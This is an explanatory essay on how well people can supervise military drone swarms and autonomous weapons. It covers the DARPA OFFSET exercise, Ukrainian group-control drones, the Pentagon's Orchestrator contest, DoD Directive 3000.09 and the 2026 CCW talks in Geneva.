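C4ISRNET's *Contractors demonstrate single-user drone swarm at DARPA experiment* reports a higher number for the Raytheon team, with one operator controlling 130 real and 30 simulated drones. This does not match any single-commander shift in the list Adams and colleagues published, though the list does not cover all 20 shifts. The Northrop team's 174 robots were 84 aircraft and 90 ground vehicles. Walker and colleagues point out that the number of robots a person controls is less informative than the number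 that have a task. Some idle robots were in reserve, and others had faults the commander did not know about.

It is also unclear how successful the missions were. Adams and colleagues write that the commanders completed them, while Walker and colleagues write more cautiously that they generally achieved "at least some" of the objectives each time. Neither paper gives scores for individual missions that readers could compare with workload.

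The two commanders were also more expert than typical users. Both had joined the project in October 2017, helped to develop the system and used the display for three to eight hours a week. When the display failed to show an order on 17 November, the commander repaired it during the mission, which a soldier with a few weeks of training could not have done. The results therefore suggest what experts can achieve, and an army would need to test ordinary operators before deciding how many robots to give them. Steinquest describes the next step as training a soldier to replace the engineer as swarm commander at another army event.

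### Identification without mistakes

The tags removed one of the hardest parts of supervising weapons. Once a camera had read a code correctly, there was no doubt whether it stood for a civilian or an enemy. The crews on the Vincennes and at the Patriot batteries had no means of identification this reliable.

A less reliable method of identification would quickly create more work. The Northrop team's swarm detected about 600 items in roughly 20 minutes, according to C4ISRNET. Suppose that the robots had to recognise real people and objects, and that their software was right 98% of the time. It would then produce

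$$600 \times 0.02 = 12$$

wrong labels in 20 minutes, or one every 100 seconds. If the commander spent 15 seconds checking each item, all 600 would take two and a half hours. The commander would have to rely on the software to choose which ones to check, and it might be most confident about some of its mistakes.

Adams and colleagues acknowledge that more errors, or a display of how certain the software is, could increase workload, and they expect that even a few live video feeds would. The team had tried video in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors because the pictures were poor and the network had little capacity. Robots inside buildings had no contact with the commander, so nobody could have checked a target there before an attack.

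The display also hid some information to avoid clutter. Hostile tags were visible from any distance, but civilians appeared only when the commander moved very close to them in the virtual town. This was reasonable for an exercise in which no civilian could be shot. If the same display were used with real weapons, a commander looking at the whole town would see the targets but not the civilians near them.

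Nobody had to make a lethal decision either. The commanders knew that a mistaken attack could at worst waste some time or lose them a robot. If people's lives had depended on their decisions, they might have checked each target for much longer, which would have reduced the number of robots they could supervise.

### Nobody timed the interventions

The study did not measure how many errors the commanders noticed, how many wrong actions they stopped, or how long this took. A low workload score cannot replace these measurements, because a commander who overlooks a mistake may feel less busy than one who notices it and tries to correct it.

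The commander could stop or recall a single robot, or cancel a whole tactic. But other new orders sometimes had no immediate effect, because a robot busy with a more important task finished it first. A tactic could also fail without any warning on the display.

During some of the network problems, the positions on the display were at least 30 seconds out of date. "We were flying blind," one of the commanders recalled. A drone flying at 10 metres per second could have crossed the town in that time.

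One incident on 17 November gives a rough idea of how long an intervention could take. At 13:31, the commander started a plan with 81 real robots, but their positions did not appear on the display. Almost immediately, drones of the oldest model began to fall, probably because of the wind. Colleagues asked the commander to call the rest back, but the commander first had to repair the connection. The recall began at 13:37, about six minutes after the launch.

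## Group control and swarms in 2026: Ukraine and the United States

The robots in the OFFSET exercise carried no weapons, and their commanders had helped build the system. By November 2026, a Ukrainian frontline battalion was using group control to deliver supplies. In the United States, companies had demonstrated attacks by small groups of drones. The Pentagon had ordered software for larger groups but had not yet published results.

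### Cargo drones at the front

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence announced on 6 November 2026 that it and Brave1, a Ukrainian programme for new military technology, were expanding group control. The operator marks an area on a map, and the software plans routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly without satellite navigation until the operator takes over each one for the final minutes.

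Launching the drones one after another can also spread out the operator's work. Suppose that a flight takes 30 minutes and the operator flies the last five by hand. If the drones take off five minutes apart, the formula for fan-out gives

$$\frac{25}{5} + 1 = 6$$

drones for one operator. If they take off only 30 seconds apart, all six arrive within two and a half minutes, and the last one has to wait more than 22 minutes for its turn. A drone that circles near the front for that long may run out of battery or attract fire.

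The Ukrainian news site Texty reports in *Ціла група дронів одночасно* ("A whole group of drones at once", 2026) that the 108th Separate Assault Battalion (the Da Vinci Wolves) was among the first to use the system regularly. The battalion doubled its deliveries within a month. Neither Texty nor the ministry gives the number of deliveries, the size of the groups or the losses. If the battalion also had more drones or better weather that month, group control would explain only part of the increase.

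The ministry attributes the drones' ability to navigate under jamming to "secure communications", so they may still depend on a working link. It does not explain what a drone does if it loses this link or arrives while the operator is busy. If the rule for these cases is bad, a cargo drone might be lost with its supplies, and an armed drone might attack without anyone's approval.

Flying the final minutes by hand keeps a person involved when an armed drone attacks. It also limits what group control can achieve, because the operator must spend those minutes on each drone. An army that wants one operator to attack with dozens of drones at once would have to give up manual control of the final approach.

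### Armed drones in Ukraine

There is much less reliable information about armed swarms. Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* reported in January 2026 that Ukrainian units operated their drones one at a time, although the country had sent more than a million to the front in the previous year. Coordinated groups were therefore probably still the exception.

Companies describe more advanced systems. In *NATO Drones*, Fink and Westlake (2026), who develop such software, urge NATO to adopt it. In the kind of operation they describe, the drones exchange information, and software helps determine which one is best placed to continue the mission, based on each drone's location, payload and chances of survival. The operator looks at what the drones have found, confirms the target and decides whether to attack.

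The two developers also write that software from the company Swarmer has supported more than 100,000 combat missions in Ukraine since April 2024. This is a maker's claim, and it does not show how many missions involved several drones or an attack. "Supported" could mean anything from helping with navigation to coordinating a strike. The number suggests that soldiers find the software useful, but it is not evidence that one person can safely supervise an armed swarm.

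Another company, 3DTech, has shown a system called Hydra for controlling groups of fibre-optic drones, according to РБК-Україна's *Людей мало, компоненти імпортні* ("Few people, imported components"). These drones receive orders through a thin cable they unroll behind them, so an enemy cannot cut off the supervisor by jamming a radio signal, although the cable can still break.

### The Orchestrator contest

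Several earlier US projects had tried to coordinate large groups of machines. Besides OFFSET, Defense One mentions a Navy project in which about a dozen autonomous boats carried out very simple manoeuvres, and another in which drones followed a choreography. Washington Technology's *DIU orders software to drive massive drone swarms* (2024) reports that the Defense Innovation Unit hired Anduril, L3Harris and Swarm Aero in November 2024 to write software for coordinating "hundreds or thousands" of machines.

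The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) started the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator contest in January 2026, together with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon office for autonomous weapons. The prizes total up to $100 million. The orchestrator has to turn an order given by voice, text or touch into instructions for air, land and sea vehicles. DIU planned a series of increasingly difficult rounds, and companies that failed one could not enter the next.

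The contest had five phases, according to Manson's February 2026 Bloomberg report, *SpaceX to compete in Pentagon contest for autonomous drone tech*. It began with software alone and moved on to real vehicles. Later phases covered sharing information about targets and finally "launch to termination", which suggests that the software would be involved in the whole attack.

SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI planned to work on every part of the Pentagon's drone swarm contest. OpenAI limited its role to translating commanders' orders into digital instructions and excluded weapons integration and authority over targets. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reports that Anthropic also submitted a proposal. Google's submission was successful, but the company withdrew after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon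 Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

The contest was supposed to take six months. According to Newsroom America, the Department of War announced on 19 November, ten months after the launch, that the programme had advanced and that the department would publish the results once the contest was complete. The announcement quotes an official as saying that the software "places the operator at the center of autonomous operations". It gives no figures for how many vehicles one person directed, how often the software misinterpreted an order or how quickly a person could stop an attack.

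The Pentagon also plans to put its scattered drone projects under a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which should reach its first working stage by 1 October 2027, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

### Three tanks in a few seconds

In January 2026, the Pentagon demonstrated a small drone attack in an experiment called Swarm Forge. A leader drone and three expendable attack drones struck three simulated tanks within seconds of each other. In the Pentagon's video, a narrator says that "the leader drone will identify what needs to be hit". But Auterion, the company whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets and left the details to the software (*DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’*, 2026).

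Both accounts could be true if the operator picked the tanks and the leader drone then located them for the others. But the difference matters if the tanks move, because a drone that has to find a tank again might choose a similar vehicle nearby. With three almost simultaneous strikes, the operator could not notice the mistake after the first one in time to stop the other two.

Another company, Scout AI, has published footage of a search-and-destroy mission with its Fury Orchestrator. According to NextGenDefense, the software confirmed a person's orders and sent several ground vehicles into hidden positions. Drones then took off from the vehicles and searched for the target. One attacked it while another kept watch and produced a report. The account mentions a person only at the beginning and does not state whether anyone approved the attack after the drones found the target.

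### Hivemind and the LUCAS drone

In May 2026, the Pentagon chose Shield AI's Hivemind software for its Low-Cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System (LUCAS). LUCAS is a one-way attack drone that costs about $35,000 and copies Iran's Shahed 136. Shield AI says that Hivemind lets the drones coordinate and adapt under a single operator. If air defences destroy some of them, the others change their routes immediately. SOFX's *Pentagon Taps Shield AI to Power LUCAS Drone Swarms With Hivemind Software* (2026) reports that a demonstration with at least ten drones was planned for the second half of the year.

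American forces used LUCAS against Iran before the Pentagon chose Hivemind. That combat use is therefore evidence about the drone, but it doesn't show whether one person can supervise a Hivemind swarm.

Shield AI describes the drones as able to "sense, decide, and act independently, without human intervention", while the operator keeps "command authority". These statements are compatible with two completely different jobs for the supervisor. The operator may choose the targets and leave the drones to decide only how to reach them, or may launch the swarm and let it choose the targets.

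### What the supervisor decides

The public descriptions answer only some of the basic questions about these systems:

| System | Who chooses the target | What the supervisor approves | Default without an answer | If contact is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian cargo drones (in use) | The operator marks the destination | The area, then flies the final minutes | Not public | Not public |
| Coordinated drones in Ukraine (in use, according to developers) | The operator confirms it | The attack | Apparently hold | They can keep navigating and dividing tasks, but the rule for attacks is not public |
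| Swarm Forge (demonstrated) | The operator, according to Auterion | The targets | Not public | Not public |
| Fury (demonstrated by its maker) | Not public | The initial orders | Not public | The maker says it works with poor communications, but the rule for attacks is not public |
| Orchestrator (in development) | Not public | Not public | Not public | It has to keep working, but the rule for attacks is not public |
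| LUCAS with Hivemind (ordered) | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |

The "hold" for the coordinated drones follows from Fink and Westlake's description, in which the person makes the final decision. If the drones attacked without an answer, the person would not be making that decision. The developers do not say whether every unit uses the software this way.

An enemy can exploit either default by jamming the radio. If the drones hold fire when they get no answer, jamming stops the attack. If they attack unless somebody vetoes it, jamming blocks the veto, and the supervisor may have to watch an attack nobody can stop. Armed forces therefore have a military reason to let drones continue without contact, especially if they expect heavy jamming.

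Designers could set one rule for when a supervisor does not answer and another for when the link fails. For example, a drone might wait for an answer while the link works and return to base if it fails. This is harder with a one-way drone such as LUCAS, which is not meant to come back. It would need another harmless option, such as circling until its fuel runs low and then crashing in an empty area.

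The guidance for the Orchestrator contest addresses part of this problem. It requires the software to show operators realistically whether they can still reach the vehicles, "preventing false assumptions of control", according to Breaking Defense. This is sensible, because a stop button that stays lit while the link is down could lead a supervisor to wait instead of warning people near the target. An accurate display would still not restore the ability to stop the drones.

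### Orders in ordinary language

Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group when the contest began, wants people to command the machines in plain language, without clicking through menus. This could reduce the training they need, and Breaking Defense points out that soldiers in combat need their hands and eyes for other things. But a plain-language order can cause a machine to do something that the person who gave it did not intend.

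The software can go wrong at several stages. In a noisy vehicle, it might transcribe "fifteen" as "fifty". It might transcribe "the bridge" correctly but pick the wrong bridge. It might also plan a route that follows the order but passes over a school, because the supervisor thought the need to avoid the school was too obvious to mention.

One sample order in the contest guidance tells the vehicles to hold their position, save battery power and "wait for further tasking unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". The order does not define a threat or say whether the vehicles should attack it, follow it, report it or retreat if one crosses the line. A human crew would probably know from training and earlier briefings which of these the commander meant, but software also needs a source for this information.

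Some defence officials told Manson that generative AI should only translate orders, not control the drones. OpenAI drew a similar boundary for its part of the contest, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026). This boundary limits the damage a language model can do, because other software with fixed rules can reject an instruction that would send a drone into a forbidden area.

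However, translation can include decisions about targets. If the model turns "threat" into "any armed vehicle", it has helped to decide what the drones may attack, even if another program later selects the vehicle. If the supervisor meant only tanks but the fixed rules permit attacks on armed vehicles, the rules will not prevent this mistake.

Even a low error rate adds up. Suppose that the software understands 98% of orders as the supervisor meant them, that its errors are independent, and that a mission requires 50 orders. The chance that it understands all of them is

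$$0.98^{50} \approx 36\%$$

Most missions would therefore contain at least one misunderstanding. Many would be harmless, such as a drone flying a little too high, and the supervisor could correct them. A misunderstood order to attack would be much harder to correct.

Military radio operators usually guard against mistakes by repeating an order back to the person who gave it. An orchestrator could do the same, but this would catch only misheard words, such as "fifty" for "fifteen". To catch the other mistakes, it would have to state the order's consequences, such as "If any armed vehicle crosses Line Bravo, drones 3 and 4 will attack it without asking you." It could also mark the affected area on a map. Checking this takes time, so it works best before launch, when nobody is waiting for the drones to react.

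The software also cannot always get clarification from the supervisor, because it has to adapt its plan to new information without waiting for instructions, and jamming may cut off communication. The problem is worse under water, where ordinary radio signals barely travel. Maritime Magazines' *Team Players* describes research in which a person gives general guidance to a software agent, which then divides the tasks among several underwater vehicles. If the software misinterprets that guidance, the supervisor may not find out for hours.

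Menus avoid some of these problems because a ready-made tactic, like those in OFFSET, always starts the same procedure. However, they make unusual orders harder to give. Combining the two methods might work better than using either alone. Supervisors could use ordinary language for movement and searches, while an order to attack would require a fixed form with fields for target type, area and time limit.

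### Two swarms that react to each other

So far, the supervisor has had to deal only with the behaviour of friendly machines. If the enemy also has a swarm, each swarm reacts to the other's reactions, and this can happen faster than either supervisor can follow.

In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre compares this danger with the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell sharply within minutes and recovered most of the loss the same afternoon. American regulators found that an automated program had been selling a large number of futures contracts at a pace that depended on trading volume, regardless of price. Fast trading programs bought these contracts and sold them on to each other. This increased the volume, which made the first program sell even faster, so the programs could cause the crash without malfunctioning.

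A five-second automatic pause in futures trading helped to end the fall. Exchanges later cancelled some of the most extreme trades. Scharre argues that war has no referee who can stop both sides, and that commanders cannot cancel an attack that has already killed people.

A simplified example shows how quickly two swarms could escalate. Suppose that Blue and Red each have 40 drones and that both have programmed their swarm to send twice as many drones as it sees coming. Each reaction takes two seconds. A single Red drone then drifts across the border because of a navigation error. The table gives the total number of drones each side has sent, first without limits and then with a rule that Blue may send no more than six without a person's approval:

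| Seconds | Blue, no limits | Red, no limits | Blue, limited to six | Red, against limited Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 8 | 8 | 16 | 6 | 12 |
| 10 | 32 | 16 | 6 | 12 |
| 12 | 32 | 40 | 6 | 12 |
| 14 | 40 | 40 | 6 | 12 |

Without limits, the loss of one drone leads both sides to send all their drones within 14 seconds. A supervisor who takes five seconds to notice the alert, seven to understand it and decide, and two to get a command to the swarm also needs 14 seconds. Stopping Blue's swarm at that point would leave it exposed to 40 Red drones.

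The comparison with the stock market has weaknesses. Trading programs can act thousands of times per second, but drones have to fly to each other, which may leave minutes between launch and attack. A swarm also runs out of drones, and a commander would hopefully not program it to double its response every time. The flash crash is evidence that automated systems can escalate together without anyone intending it, but it can't be used to estimate how likely or how fast such escalation would be in a battle.

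### Setting limits before launch

A common reply to Scharre's argument is that people do not have to intervene during the fight if they have set limits beforehand. They can limit where a swarm may attack, which types of target it may attack, how long the mission lasts and how many drones it may use. Each drone can store these limits, so they still apply when the radio fails, and they take effect much faster than a supervisor's command.

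The example supports this reply, because Blue's limit ends the escalation after eight seconds even though Red has no limit and nobody intervenes. But Blue then has six drones facing twelve. This restraint may have prevented a battle if the Red drone drifted across by accident, but if it was the start of an attack, Blue may lose its six drones while the supervisor is still deciding whether to send more. If both sides had the same limit, they would stop at six each, but neither could easily check the other's limit. Each would also have a reason to set a higher limit in case the other did.

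Limits also depend on what people knew when they set them. Suppose Blue allows attacks on vehicles in a valley for the next 20 minutes because reconnaissance has found only military trucks there. A bus travelling at 15 metres per second covers 18 kilometres in that time, so it could be far outside the valley at launch and inside it when the drones arrive.

Fink and Westlake warn that there may be little chance to correct poor intelligence once drones have entered contested airspace and communications begin to fail. They want NATO to define how accurate, recent and well-verified information must be before it can support an autonomous mission. In the bus example, such a standard might require a shorter time limit or another check of the valley just before the attack. Both would protect civilians better, but a shorter limit also gives the drones less time to find their targets, and another check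 helps only if a person or software can recognise the bus.

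## What the rules ask of the supervisor: Directive 3000.09 and the Geneva talks

US military policy already limits where and for how long a weapon may fight by itself. *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires autonomous weapon systems to complete an attack within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do this must stop the attack or get further input from the operator before continuing.

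The directive's best-known requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington, has pointed out that it does not define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) called the new version a missed opportunity to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 directive. The vagueness has one practical advantage, because a gun that shoots at incoming shells and a drone that hunts for vehicles among houses need different amounts of human judgement, and a single definition would probably be too strict for the gun or too loose for the drone. But it also means that a supervisor who thinks eight systems are too many for one person has no rule to cite.

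The directive does not require a person in the loop. It treats autonomous weapons with a supervisor as a special type, and the operator of such a weapon must be able to step in and end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

Displays must also make clear which actions the operator needs to take and which the machine will take, and they must show the system's status. There must be clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The armed services must also test the weapons under realistic conditions, look for unexpected behaviour and certify that the operators have had suitable training.

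### One supervisor with eight guns

Suppose that eight guns like the one at the imaginary air base protect a larger base. Each has a 20-second countdown and a veto button, and one supervisor watches all of them. Designers can do much of what the directive requires before the guns arrive, but every requirement also leaves some work for the person:

| Requirement | What designers can build in | What takes the supervisor's attention |
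|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | A veto, and the information needed to use it | Deciding whether each target is the right one |
| Limits of time and area | Software that stops the gun at the limit | Noticing when the limits no longer suit the situation |
| Stopping or asking | A gun that holds fire and sends a question | Answering the question |
| Clear display | A countdown that shows what the gun will do next | Reading it in time |
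| Feedback on status | A warning when a sensor fails | Noticing the warning |
| Switching off | A switch for each gun | Deciding which gun to switch off |

The rules in the middle column can be met as well for eight guns as for one, because each gun comes with its own display and switch. The supervisor's work, in the right-hand column, can grow eightfold, but the supervisor has no more time. If all eight countdowns start together, each check takes 15 seconds and a veto takes two seconds to reach the gun, the supervisor can review only one target. The other seven guns fire without a review, even though their designers followed every rule about displays.

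A master switch for all eight guns would be much faster. The directive allows one, but using it during a real missile attack would leave the base without its guns.

The rule about stopping or asking can also create a queue. Suppose eight armed drones take off together to search a valley, with permission to attack for 20 minutes. If all eight are mid-attack when the time runs out, they may all request an extension at once. At 15 seconds per answer, the last drone waits two minutes. It has to hold fire until then, so the queue leads to missed targets but not to an unreviewed attack. Commanders could avoid the queue by giving the drones different time limits or by having them break off automatically.

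This protection works only if the weapon can detect a problem. When Patriot's computer mistook the Tornado for a missile, the aircraft matched its criteria for one. A gun that makes a similar mistake may find its target inside the permitted area, with plenty of time left, and fire without requesting operator input.

### No maximum number of systems

The directive sets no maximum number of weapon systems per person, and it doesn't mention swarms. A single limit wouldn't suit every job, because military drone operators could monitor the technical health of far more drones than they could manage cameras for. The Pentagon could instead require a tested number for each weapon and each job.

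Parts of the existing text would support this. Before an autonomous weapon enters service, senior officials must verify that tests or exercises have shown that its displays, procedures and training are good enough for appropriate human judgement. They could insist on a demonstration in which one supervisor handles eight simultaneous alerts from eight guns. Commanders must also use a weapon in a way that is consistent with how it was tested and how its operators were trained. If the army tested the guns with one operator each, giving one person eight would arguably break this rule.

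The rules for later changes are weaker. A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. The number of operators is not on this list, so an army could cut the crew for eight guns from eight people to one without a new review, provided that it did not modify the guns. Officials must monitor changes in how people use a weapon, which might include such a cut, but the directive does not specify whether it does.

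### Which weapons need senior approval

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. Supervised weapons that protect bases, or crewed vehicles and ships, are exempt if they are meant to target equipment in sudden or massed attacks. A similar exemption covers weapons that protect drones and other remotely operated or autonomous vehicles.

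The eight guns would qualify for the exemption. But it covers the situations in which a supervisor has the least time, and it depends on what the weapon is intended to shoot at. Patriot crews in Iraq were also there to shoot down missiles, and they shot down friendly aircraft.

Exempt weapons don't need the extra check by the three officials, but they still have to meet the general requirements for judgement, testing and displays. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the check for other autonomous weapons in cases of urgent military need.

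### Proposals to change the American rules

In a memorandum on 5 June 2026, the president ordered a revision of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. According to Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, his wider aim is for the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so parts of the 2023 text may no longer apply.

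A revision of the directive could speed up adoption by shortening the senior review, which would change little in the control room. Dropping the rule that a weapon must stop or get operator input before exceeding its limits would affect the supervisor directly, because a drone could then continue an attack past those limits while its request for input was still waiting in the queue.

The definitions are also disputed. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that they need an update because people cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is. The disagreement matters most for software that directs weapons without being part of any single one.

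Suppose a program assigns targets to eight drones, and each drone attacks only the target it receives. Viewed separately, each drone resembles an ordinary guided munition, and the program is not a weapon. The directive applies only to weapon systems, so an official might conclude that neither the program nor the drones need a senior review. Another official could reply that together they form one autonomous weapon, because no person has selected the targets.

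The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, has proposed treating software that directs weapons as an autonomous weapon itself. This would settle the argument in favour of the second official. It would also rightly focus the review on this software, because the software determines how many questions reach the supervisor at once and what happens to those that nobody answers, which tests of a single drone cannot show.

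Developers change such software often, and under the proposal each substantial change to its algorithms could require another senior review. The definition would also need a clear boundary. If it covered every program that only suggests a target or a weapon, as the Air Force's planning tools do, the three officials might have to review a great deal of ordinary planning software.

Members of Congress have proposed measures on human control of autonomous weapons and on AI that recommends the use of force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that a Senate committee had approved rules on these technologies. A committee vote does not change the law by itself, because both chambers must pass the same text before it goes to the president.

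A law on recommendations could cover tools that fall outside the directive because they are not weapons. If the law only required a person to approve every recommendation, someone who approved one every three seconds would comply. It might be better to require supervisors to catch a certain share of bad recommendations in realistic tests.

### One weapon or eight?

Governments have also discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties. A group of government experts finished a three-year round of talks in Geneva on 4 September 2026 and adopted its report by consensus, as its chair later told a United Nations committee. The report contains "elements" that governments could use in a later agreement, binding or not, but it is not itself a treaty.

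One element describes lethal autonomous weapon systems. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an analysis by the legal scholar Aurel Sari, quotes the description as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and attack a target, causing loss of life, without its operator intervening.

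An earlier draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), required the combination to be "functionally integrated". The chair said the new wording meant the same thing, but Sari doubts this. In his example, a military weather station sends data to a missile battery that could fire without that data. The old wording would have excluded the station because the battery does not need it, but the new wording may include it because the two operate together.

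Sari also considers a network in which a sensor finds a target, a computer checks it and a weapon elsewhere attacks it. These roles can pass from one machine to another during a battle, so people may not be able to tell beforehand which combination counts as the weapon. Lawyers might then have to review sensors that were never meant to be weapons, just because they could contribute to an attack.

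The broad wording "one or more weapons" helps someone supervising eight linked systems, because the systems and the software that connects them could count as one weapon. Governments would then have to ask whether people can control the whole network. If each system counted as a separate weapon, it could pass its review with a fresh supervisor who has nothing else to do. The wording would also cover an armed swarm that can select and attack targets by itself.

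According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair also clarified shortly before the report's adoption that a "specific group of targets" means a group that people have picked out, such as a particular formation, and not a category within which the machine picks the objects. The American directive makes almost the same distinction. It counts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific target group, but not a model of tank.

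A supervisor who orders eight drones to attack the column on the northern road has selected the targets, but one who orders them to attack any tank in the valley lets the drones select the targets and cannot know how many attacks will follow.

### "Judgement and control" or "control and judgement"

The most disputed part of the Geneva text was about the human's role. A draft from June 2026 said that lawful use of these weapons requires "human judgement and control". In the final week, delegates argued over whether to change this to "control and human judgement".

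The change affects meaning as well as style. 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), a South Korean news magazine article about the lower bar for human control, explains the two terms as Pakistan had presented them a year earlier. Judgement means deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive and whether people have taken feasible precautions. Control means being able to act on that judgement by starting or stopping an attack, or by changing its method or target.

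By this definition, the supervisor has control over all eight guns, because every veto button works, but has time to exercise judgement about only one. If the radio link fails, the supervisor can still judge an attack but can no longer stop it.

Portugal and Pakistan wanted to keep "human" in front of both words, since "control" alone could mean control by a machine. Another delegation, in a United Nations transcript, argued that human control is necessary to determine who is legally responsible for a war crime. Responsibility would be difficult to determine for the seven guns that fire without a review. Blaming the supervisor would be unfair if nobody could have checked eight targets in 20 seconds, so responsibility would have to extend to the people who decided on the staffing.

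The talks seem to have settled on the phrase "control and human judgement". Türkiye used it to describe the text in a statement on the last evening. 한겨레21 attributes the removal of "human control" to the United States and other countries. Türkiye also said that it did not read the phrase as requiring constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use.

### What disappeared from the text

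The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had warned against weakening the text. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it supported a draft from July as a basis for negotiations and especially wanted to keep four detailed measures on human judgement and control. It also proposed adding a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and limiting other targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. This limit would exclude a civilian bus carrying soldiers, which can be a lawful target for a while and then return to civilian use before the weapon strikes.

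The second addition would help an overloaded supervisor. Whether a bus is a lawful target depends on who is in it at that moment, so someone has to keep checking, while a warship is still a military object an hour later. The supervisor would still need to know whose warship it is and whether an attack would harm civilians nearby.

Comparing the June draft with the final report, 한겨레21 found that delegates had removed several safeguards:

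- **A limit on the number of attacks.** The draft had included limits on how many attacks a weapon could carry out autonomously.
- **A ban on unpredictable effects.** It would have applied where people could not anticipate and limit the effects of an attack as the law requires. Israel objected that the law only demands a reasonable assessment based on the available information, and the United States considered the ban redundant. Austria replied that the passage had been in the text for a long time without objections.
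- **Human approval for changed missions.** A weapon in operation could not have made substantial changes to its targets or mission without a person's action or approval.
- **Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability.** Russia, India and Israel said that some of these terms were unclear. A representative of the University of Nottingham then offered definitions, but the terms still disappeared.

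The rule about changed missions may have survived in another form. In its statement, Türkiye says that a paragraph 36(d) still allows autonomous functions within "mission parameters" that a person has authorised.

Losing the limit on attacks matters most for this subject, because it would have restricted what the weapons could do while the supervisor was busy. Suppose the limit were three attacks before a person has to decide again. The eight guns could carry out $8 \times 3 = 24$ attacks without a new decision if they count as separate weapons, but only three if they count as one combined weapon. Such a limit would therefore have needed a clear answer to whether a network is one weapon or many.

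Traceability would also have been useful. The Nottingham representative defined it as the ability to record, preserve and reconstruct a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Such records could show when two matching labels came from the same radar.

Türkiye argued that nobody can demand absolute predictability from a learning system. Pakistan answered that it was asking only for predictable systems, not absolute predictability. Both points are reasonable, and a text could have accommodated them by requiring predictable behaviour under stated conditions, much as the Nottingham definition did.

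Another late change shows how hard it is to write rules about attention. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from the day before the adoption, the chair says he amended one paragraph because "an understanding is difficult to ensure". The new draft required only that people *can* understand. An engineer can test whether a trained person understands a display in a quiet room, but whether a supervisor understands eight displays during an attack depends on staffing and the situation, which a rule about the display does not cover.

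### The conference in November

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concluded that the weakened text was still a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. The parties to the CCW met in November to decide whether to start negotiations.

The Geneva talks did not produce a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), decisions under the CCW require consensus, and the United States and Russia were among those opposed. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing humanitarian law, which limits how armies may fight, already covers these weapons. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding agreement.

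On 21 November, the conference instead gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. Governments will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador led the conference, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for binding rules.

The drafters could use this time to restore a limit on autonomous attacks. The majority of 98 does not make this likely, because governments that wanted a shorter text in September would again have to agree.

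### Sharkey: deliberate on every attack

Behind the dispute over wording is a disagreement about *when* a person has to exercise judgement. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, in *Staying in the Loop* (2016), wants it to happen for each attack. He distinguishes five levels of control:

| Level | Who does what | Sharkey's view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting the attack | Required standard |
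| 2 | Software lists targets and a person chooses | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person approves it | Not acceptable |
| 4 | Software selects a target and a person has limited time for a veto | Not acceptable |
| 5 | Software selects and attacks without a person | Not acceptable |

At level 1, the person needs to know the situation around the target at the time of the attack, have enough time to think about whether the attack is necessary and what harm it is likely to cause, and be able to stop it quickly. Level 3 keeps a person in the loop, but Sharkey rejects it because of automation bias.

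His argument draws on psychological research that distinguishes fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. Fast thinking works well for routine tasks, but it suppresses doubt and leads people to overlook missing evidence. Slow thinking lets people consider what else the object might be, but when they need to deliberate, a countdown leaves them only fast thinking. The shootdown of the Tornado supports this, since the crew that fired had about a minute and a symbol that showed no uncertainty.

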